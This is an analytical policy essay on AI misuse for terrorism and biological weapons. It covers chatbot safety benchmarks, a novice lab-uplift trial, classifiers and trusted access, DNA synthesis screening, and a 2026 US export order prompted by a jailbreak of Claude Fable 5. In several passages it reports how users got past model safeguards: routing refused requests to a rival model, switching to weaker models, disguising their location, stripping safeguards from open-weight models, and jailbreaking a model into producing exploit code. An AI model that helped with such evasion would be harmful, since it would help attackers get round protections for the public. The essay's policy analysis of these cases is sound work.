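Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. That is a fair description of what a persistent user could get from a chatbot, since real users can rephrase a request or keep asking. It is less convincing as a claim about danger, because the testers graded text and did not measure what a person could do with it. They also covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list, and results for the other 125 could be better or worse.

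The organisation has a stake in the results too. It paid for the benchmark, recommends that developers test for terrorist misuse as a separate category, and offers to build its own list of misuses into their testing. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, also runs the company QuantSpark AI. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and developers who grade their own models have a larger stake. But an independent replication would be valuable, because the same people chose the requests, graded the answers and proposed the remedy.

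IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a separate investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten consumer chatbots helped testers posing as teenagers to plan attacks. Google and OpenAI replied that newer models had better safety features. The eight-in-ten figure is not directly comparable with the pilot's one-third, because the first is a share of chatbots and the second is a share of responses. A chatbot that helped only occasionally could fail the first test and do well on the second.

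Tech Against Terrorism followed the pilot in October 2026 with a test of more than 130 models. Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests* reports that three in five failed, as did every model whose safeguards had been removed. One small Meta model scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. The article also says the study found no evidence of terrorist groups using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. That is hard to reconcile with a tracker that lists many ChatGPT cases, unless the finding covers only the altered models. If it does, terrorists have barely begun to use the most compliant models in the test.

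According to HeadTopics, the inquiry also found that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for help with attacks, while other models refused 80%. Models in the pilot fully refused only 57% of requests on average, so the 80% must come from a narrower comparison or a different test. It would be rash to rank ChatGPT against other models using these figures.

### Efficiency or transformation

Many people who study terrorism are unimpressed by terrorists' use of chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns and bombs, which account for more than 80% of attacks, are dependable, and an attacker who expects only one chance has good reason to avoid a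 method that might not work.

History partly supports the sceptics. Terrorists usually innovate by finding new uses for cheap, familiar things. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA adapted a Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use such weapons, which take practical skill as well as information.

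Commercial chatbots also have drawbacks for terrorists. They sometimes invent facts, which is dangerous for anyone handling explosives. They also leave records that investigators can find. After the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, for example, investigators established that the man behind it had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. Internet access can also be scarce where terrorism is worst. Only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025, and fewer than 20% in Mozambique.

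Propaganda is the best-documented use, but sceptics doubt that AI changes much even there. A group can now produce far more propaganda, but so can everyone else, and people have no more attention to give it. Recruitment still tends to involve friends, relatives and personal grievances. Jihadist movements, which prize scriptural authority, may also lose credibility with followers who learn that AI wrote a sermon.

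According to Juelich's interviews, low internet access didn't stop Boko Haram from using chatbots, because one connected unit could answer questions for a whole faction. Religious scruples don't seem to have held back its commanders either, at least for military purposes. But the interviews do little to settle the worry about chatbots inventing facts. Modern Ghana reports that one former member told Juelich the group believed AI "knows everything". People who believe that are unlikely to notice when AI is wrong, and may credit it for improvements that came from practice.

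The interviews are consistent with the sceptics' main claim that AI makes existing methods more efficient without producing new kinds of attack. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, draws much the same conclusion from his own research. He expects AI to act as a "force multiplier" and thinks brand new weapons are less likely, but he also thinks AI could make terrorist groups much more dangerous.

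He can hold both views because AI could increase deaths just by making existing kinds of attack more efficient. Suppose AI raised the yearly chance of a serious conventional attack in the worked example from 20% to 25% and made the average attack 20% more damaging. The expected loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 without any attacker doing anything new. The sceptics are right that terrorists' use of AI doesn't imply a transformation, but that doesn't mean the effect is small.

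How much a chatbot helps a terrorist probably depends on who is using it. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, warn against both panic and complacency. They note that al-Qaeda and Islamic State are highly decentralised and rely partly on sympathisers who act in their name. Tools that make planning easier are especially useful to these sympathisers. A chatbot could make more difference to a teenager at home, who may have nobody else to ask, than to an experienced bomb-maker with colleagues.

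Tech Against Terrorism replies that the sceptics' own account of what terrorists prefer is a reason to worry. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed is cheap, adaptable and private, and a group that runs it offline leaves no records with a provider. This is a good argument about what terrorists might adopt next, but weak evidence about what they use now, since the groups in Juelich's study used well-known chatbots and paid for subscriptions.

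### Conventional attacks and CBRN

Governments and developers design most of their tests around rare, catastrophic events. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the main developers to test models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review before release and a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. Neither the agreements nor the order has a separate category for terrorism, so the tests cover a terrorist's request for help with a pathogen but not with a shooting.

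The pattern extends beyond the United States. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) examined government and industry frameworks in Western countries and found little or no integrated assessment of how terrorists might use frontier models. The frameworks cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and include terrorism as one possible motive for the first two. The UK's AI Security Institute, like its American counterpart, considers AI-enabled terrorism a credible danger when it involves cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

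US legislators have shown some interest in filling the gap. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by unanimous voice vote in November 2025. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to produce a yearly assessment of the threat from terrorist organisations that use generative AI. Because it concerns what terrorists are doing, it wouldn't by itself require developers to test their models.

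A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN threats and to hire people who know about terrorism. The case for this is that conventional attacks are far more likely and attackers already use chatbots to prepare them. Testers can also check their assumptions against real cases, which they can't do for an AI-assisted pandemic because there hasn't been one.

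The case for putting CBRN first rests on scale and on how much AI helps an attacker. In the worked example, biological terrorism has an expected loss of 1.5 and conventional terrorism 0.2, so a 10% cut in the first prevents as much expected loss as a 75% cut in the second. People have long carried out bombings and shootings without AI, so a chatbot's refusal may only delay them. Expert help with a pathogen might be what an attacker lacks, although how much it adds has to be judged from the evidence on biological safeguards.

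These arguments are compatible more often than their proponents suggest, because a company can't tell from the size of a risk where its next hour of work will do the most good. Suppose another year of effort would reduce biological terrorism by 2%, since specialists have already done the easy things, and conventional terrorism by 20%, since hardly anybody has started. The biological work would save 0.03 and the conventional work 0.04, though different guesses could reverse the order. The pilot's uneven refusal rates suggest that some easy improvements remain on the conventional side, and making them wouldn't require anybody to stop work on pathogens.

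Equal importance is harder to justify if it means equal restrictions. Few people ask about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and a provider can ask them for credentials. But almost everybody asks about knives, vehicles, crowds or encrypted messaging. Vetting them all would be absurd, so the realistic measures against conventional attacks are better refusals and attention to suspicious patterns of use. Both are also use restrictions, but the second requires a provider to watch its customers.

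The documented cases support only the weaker part of the argument for access limits. In the worked example, the main benefit of these limits was preventing biological attacks. Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members told Juelich they were open to mass-casualty weapons.

One way to reason about an attack that hasn't happened is a pre-mortem, in which people imagine a failure and work backwards to its causes. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich, do this for Harvard's Belfer Center in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). They consider how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, made at any point in a model's life, could contribute to an attack. If that many decisions could be partly to blame, that would be a reason not to rely on a single safeguard.

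Casper and colleagues end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. They intend the predictions to be falsifiable, an improvement on most warnings about terrorism, which no outcome could refute. But the predictions can be tested only if such an attack happens, so until then they are most useful as a list of weaknesses to look for. They also leave out guns and conventional bombs, so they can't be used to settle whether companies should give those weapons as much weight as cyber, biological and chemical ones.

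The commentary in Breaking Defense also appeals to the companies' self-interest. It argues that because AI and the data centres it needs are already unpopular with the American public, one major attack in which AI played a visible part could lead to hurried rules, such as direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection, export controls and limits on distributing models. These rules would slow American developers and help China.

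Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an attack involving AI led to a similar response, terrorism would add to two of the other risks. Limits on distributing AI could weaken the country against its rivals, and compulsory data collection could strengthen an autocratic government. The expected loss from a conventional attack would then be larger than its direct damage, which supports the case for giving such attacks more attention.

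The second half is more speculative. Whether hurried rules would help China depends on what the rules said and on whether China's government also tightened its own after such an attack. The attacker's choice of model also matters, because American companies might prevent every misuse of their own products and still face new rules after somebody used a foreign open-weight model. A company could also use the fear of hasty legislation to argue against every rule proposed in calmer times, which would leave legislators with nothing prepared when an attack came.

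## Safeguards against biological misuse

Developers began restricting biological uses of their models when they could no longer rule out that the models were dangerous, long before anyone could show that they were.

### Restriction before proof

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of its own safety rules, as a precaution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year. According to Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models fell well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. At that stage, Anthropic therefore aimed its safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons.

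Anthropic can't give the same assurance about its newer models. Its 2026 system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks, distinguish the danger of known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from that of novel ones (CB-2).

Anthropic relies on classifiers to guard against novices who want known weapons. These programs read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Novel weapons are harder to guard against, because an expert working on one can ask questions that look like ordinary science. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for vetted users.

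In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Because the evidence was uncertain, the company still launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

The argument for restricting a model that might be dangerous is that releasing a dangerous model could do far more harm than restricting a harmless one. Restricting a harmless model frustrates biologists, but the company can lift the restriction later, whereas a dangerous model could contribute to an epidemic before the company learns of the danger. Another reason to act early is that some safeguards will take years to build, according to RAND (2026), an American research organisation. A government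 that waits until the danger is undeniable will not have those safeguards ready.

No test can prove a model harmless, so if developers restrict every model whose risks they can't rule out, they will probably restrict every capable model from now on. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that biological data are uncertain, results vary from one setting to another, and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and struggle to write down. All of this makes uplift hard to measure. A developer that is willing to relax its precautions should state in advance what evidence would persuade it to do so.

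### A trial with 153 novices

The most useful evidence of that kind comes from a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

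The participants attempted five tasks that together simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute when nothing blocked them. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

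| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders only) | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row offers little reassurance because only nine people completed the core sequence. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

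After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 85% chance it helped at all. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Beginners struggled to turn the models' knowledge into results. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some of their faith in it, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

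The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner at the bench, but much weaker evidence about the risk from current models. Newer models have replaced those in the trial, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last weeks. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A determined attacker might practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks, but would have to obtain a working laboratory and materials without attracting attention, whereas the researchers supplied both. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

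The trial also provides a rough check on the worked example, which assumes that access limits halve the risk of biological terrorism. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *u*, then removing all of its help cuts the risk by 1 − 1/*u*, so halving the risk requires *u* to be 2. With an uplift of 1.42, even perfect limits would cut the risk by only 30%, and their net benefit would fall from 0.65 to about 0.34. They would still do more good than harm at any uplift above about 1.07. A beginner's success at one laboratory task is a crude proxy for the chance of an attack, but the calculation suggests that access limits can be worthwhile even if the uplift is modest, provided that the limits work.

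Other studies have reached different results. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online reference page, notes that a RAND study published in January 2024 found no statistically significant uplift in planning biological attacks. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), however, reports that controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger results with AI. The studies tested different people on different tasks, so they do not establish a rising trend. Someone with a little training may spot an error that a beginner would follow, and Hong and colleagues note that most earlier studies tested written plans, not practical work.

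### Classifiers, monitoring and trusted access

A classifier scores each request or answer for how dangerous it seems, and the provider blocks any that score above a chosen threshold. At almost any threshold, it will block more scientists than attackers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a provider receives a million questions about biology, ten of them from people planning an attack. If its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will stop nine or ten attackers' questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Even a much better classifier would block more legitimate questions than dangerous ones.

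Monitoring for suspicious patterns across many questions or accounts works only if the provider keeps records of what its customers ask. Some business customers pay for services that retain no data, which prevents this kind of monitoring. They often have good reasons, since a drug company's questions, for example, can reveal its plans.

Trusted access relaxes the restrictions for vetted scientists. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes the aim in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) as "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". Scientists already accept a similar arrangement for human genome data, which they often have to apply to use. But vetting can miss people who don't know their work serves a weapons programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of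 them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. They would have had real credentials and could have described their research honestly.

These safeguards already hinder some legitimate research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company also said that protein design and other biological research capabilities were not generally available in its most capable model. Biologists whom Anthropic hasn't approved must therefore do without its best tool or use a less restricted competitor. Trusted access reduces this problem for established laboratories, but it probably helps less for scientists who work alone or in countries the provider doesn't serve.

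### The cases in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's September report shows how these safeguards work against users who try to get around them. It describes five cases of biological research that could also support weapons development. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not allege that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account.

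In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military research institute that would give the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, new or enhanced properties. Anthropic's investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a service that kept no data. The platform's developer also built a system that sent questions to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

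Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of research, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave little more than clerical help.

The classifiers blocked less in the remaining cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two others used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifiers blocked little of this work because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these users were experts working on new compounds. One of the two told Claude to keep the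 descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

Premise 2 requires providers to tell terrorists from students, and these cases suggest that they often can't do so from the conversation alone. In the chikungunya case, both the request and the institution behind it were worrying. Anthropic concludes that providers need information about accounts and institutions, and some retained data. This conclusion suits a company that sells vetted access, but the company's own evidence supports it. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so blocking them all would have stopped mainly harmless work.

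The cases provide little evidence about terrorism, however, because the users had laboratories, colleagues and state funding, and some of them could probably have done the work without Claude. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but will not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state programme. The trial studied novices who lacked the skills, and the threat report covered scientists whose intent was unproven, so neither source measures how much AI would help a terrorist group with moderate skills and a clear intent to kill.

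### Aum Shinrikyo and the physical obstacles

The closest historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose members tried to make biological weapons as well as sarin. According to the EA Crux Project page, the group had money and trained scientists but still failed with biological agents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) finds that terrorists and other non-state attackers have repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success, because such weapons are intrinsically hard to build and use.

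Aum's failure shows that a group with educated members and plenty of money can still lack something it needs. Guerra likewise argues that getting information from an AI model is one small step for an attacker, who must also obtain materials, make and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

People who fear AI can draw the opposite lesson from Aum's failure. If its scientists failed because they had nobody experienced to ask, a good AI assistant might have given them the help they needed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, worries that advanced models could supply tacit knowledge and help users troubleshoot in real time. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had a version of that help in 2025, and most of them still failed. It is much less certain that a trained team would fail with a 2026 model. But even with better advice, the team would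 still need to obtain materials, which controls outside the model are meant to restrict.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it chemically, a process called synthesis. Synthesis has medical uses, but it also weakens the long-standing protection of keeping dangerous viruses in secure facilities. Only two highly secure sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold natural smallpox, but its genetic sequence is freely available online. Stewart notes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that scientists had recreated the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA by 2017.

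A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems legitimate, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single poorly regulated supplier can become a loophole for everyone.

AI can also make screening harder. According to the EA Crux Project page, a Microsoft research project found that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of dangerous sequences that screening software missed. A software update raised detection to about 97%. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design novel organisms, although it describes that ability as well beyond the AI systems of the time.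 Scientists have since shown that AI models can design entirely new viruses, according to a RAND (2026) podcast, though these viruses infect bacteria, not people.

The US government has begun to respond by changing what companies must look for. Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October 2026 the federal standard covers sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This is the right target, but it is hard to meet because predicting what a new sequence does is a research problem. When Ram wrote on 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised to help companies comply.

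The larger gap is that the new U.S. screening policy covers only federally funded science. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's screening framework and promised a stronger one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the new policy workable and urges Congress to extend it to everyone else. Without such a law, the policy does not cover people who spend private money, as a terrorist presumably would.

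Compulsory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has wide support. In a June 2026 open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity specialists from the left and the right in calling for it. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have a bill in the Senate, and the House has a narrower bipartisan one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that the synthesis industry supports codified requirements. She names congressional gridlock and the risk that companies will capture their regulator among the main obstacles. The AI companies' enthusiasm also deserves a little scepticism, because the duty would fall on other companies.

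### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy that treats DNA screening as one layer among several. Guerra and her colleagues considered biological attacks at least ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. They looked at each stage of an attack before release and asked where an obstacle would do most good. They recommend nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through trusted access and safeguards for open models.
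- One expands the screening of customers and products, such as synthetic DNA.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments.
- Three deter attackers, through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and responding quickly to an outbreak.

The mix of safeguards reflects the range of possible attackers. A lone individual may give up after failing to obtain information or materials. A state can overcome both obstacles, but may hold back if it expects others to identify it or contain the outbreak quickly. Such deterrence would do little against an apocalyptic cult that doesn't care about being caught, but a fast medical response would still save lives.

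Companies that share warning signs might detect a plot that none of them could identify alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's reasoning that an attacker might try several AI models, contact several DNA suppliers and buy materials from several shops, so that each would see only something ambiguous. But a central body that can combine scientists' AI conversations with their purchases would also be a powerful surveillance tool. A government that builds one needs rules on who may search its records and for what purpose, or it will increase the risk of autocracy while reducing biological risk.

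### Where more effort would help most

Unlike model safeguards, DNA screening doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of AI model. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. An attacker who removes them avoids classifiers but may still have to order DNA.

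Suppose that safeguards on closed models would stop 40% of biological attackers, but half of those stopped could switch to an open model. The safeguards would then cut the risk by only 20%, saving 0.3 of the 1.5 in expected loss. Universal screening that stopped 30% of attackers would save 0.45, because they couldn't avoid it by switching models. Together, the two would save 0.66 if they worked independently, and less if attackers skilled enough to beat one could usually beat the other. These percentages are invented, and a government with better estimates could replace them.

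Attackers can also evade screening by switching suppliers. Even if 95% of orders go to companies that screen, an attacker who knows the market will order from one that doesn't. The few suppliers that don't screen therefore matter more than their share of sales suggests, which is a good reason to require screening by law rather than rely on voluntary promises. A government can compel suppliers in its territory to screen, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

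Screening DNA orders would miss attackers who never place one, such as a state laboratory that may be able to make its own DNA or a thief who might steal a sample. Model safeguards can still hinder people whom screening misses, so neither measure makes the other redundant. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology (2026)*, a paper on RAND's website, lists both kinds of measure as priorities, including filters on biological design tools and better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

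Safeguards as a whole might greatly reduce the risk. The Longterm Wiki, another online reference work, reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts thought that AI could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that safeguards could bring it almost back to 0.3%. These are opinions about events that haven't happened. In the United States, additional effort would probably help more if directed at DNA screening than at the leading developers' models, because those developers already restrict biology heavily, whereas private buyers of DNA remain outside the federal policy.

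Screening also avoids most of the trade-off with rivalry. It doesn't slow training, deny anyone chips or reduce the number of paying customers for a model. ChinaTalk notes that the burden falls mainly on synthesis companies, so AI developers lose very little. In the worked example, the expected loss from rivalry would stay at 3.0.

The biotechnology industry has more at stake, because customers who dislike American checks might order from abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's count. RAND finds that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Hopkins suggests using the size of the American market to make foreign suppliers screen if they want to sell there. That would not affect suppliers with no American customers, which is one reason to seek an agreement with China.

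Restrictions on biological data could do more to weaken a country's position, because researchers use the same data to develop medicines. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that overreaching regulation could slow American biomedical and AI innovation. Guerra proposes funding the production of new data for curing diseases while reserving the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists, Axios reports. The harm to competitiveness would then depend largely on how many datasets officials restricted and how long scientists had to wait for access.

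## The 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5

Developers have imposed most restrictions on biological uses of AI. In June 2026, however, the US government restricted Anthropic because it was concerned about hacking, and the public lost access to the company's most powerful generally available model for 19 days.

### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws.

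At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

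The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation from either party and traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

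SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury Secretary about the findings. It also cites David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, as saying that the White House first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

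On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American users. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

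Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this buffer a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak only gets a user answers to requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

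Anthropic classes Amazon's finding as minor. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a Fable 5 request is blocked, the user is notified and gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

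If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier stops Fable 5 from doing something an attacker could get a cheaper model to do, so it adds very little security. But Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a strong incentive to play down the problem.

The better argument for the order is that once officials heard Amazon's researchers had got past one safeguard, they could not be sure the others would hold. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep that ability from the public. That might justify a shutdown of a few days while officials found out whether the other safeguards worked. It is harder to justify 19 days, or a letter that didn't tell the company what to fix.

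Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's technical staff;
- to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

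These may matter more than the classifier because they apply to future models. Anthropic may not have made them entirely freely. The government had just shut down the company's best products, and Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult if investors feared another shutdown.

Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if weaker models can do the same things. A scale like this would give officials a better basis for action than alarm, although a developer shouldn't be the only one to score jailbreaks of its own model.

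### Nationality as a filter

The order restricted use rather than training, cutting off access to a model Anthropic had already trained. It did not limit the company's chips or stop work on the next model. The ban on access by foreign staff came closest to restricting training, since those employees could no longer use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to help build a successor.

Rivalry with China, rather than terrorism, seems to have been the main motive for the order. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that the jailbreak made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. But a government that wanted to cut terrorists off from a closed model quickly might well use the same powers, so it still matters how well they would work against terrorists.

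Barring a group is a good way to stop terrorists only if terrorists are much more common in that group. Suppose 100 million people use a model, 80 million of them foreign, and one user in every five million is planning an attack, whatever their nationality. Barring foreigners would stop 16 attackers and miss four. It would also cut off about five million harmless people for each attacker stopped, the same ratio as switching the model off for everyone. Even if attackers were ten times as common among foreigners, the bar would still cut off about 500,000 harmless people for each attacker stopped.

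The documented cases give little reason to think screening by nationality would work better in practice. The man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, who had asked ChatGPT about explosives, was an American soldier. Boko Haram's members are not American, but supporters in other countries already helped manage the group's accounts, and an American among them could have passed a nationality check.

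Such a check would also be hard to build. Many people use a model without logging in to it, because their employer has connected it to a sales platform or a code-management tool. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company could break the rules if a foreign employee's request reached a controlled model through one of these systems, even inside the United States. Companies would need to know the nationality of everyone whose requests their software passes on, including contractors.

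The order made no exception for allies. According to SiliconANGLE, British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesman said that security measures should not discriminate against partners, and two leading French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic developers such as Mistral. If enough foreign customers left, the lost revenue could cancel the benefit of access limits. A 19-day interruption wouldn't do that, but a foreign hospital choosing a supplier has to consider that access could be interrupted again.

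Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* notes that they included the trusted partners Anthropic had selected to repair software. Anyone could still use the rival models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because none can resist jailbreaks perfectly. This is a good argument against that standard but not against recalls in general, since a government could recall only models with severe jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

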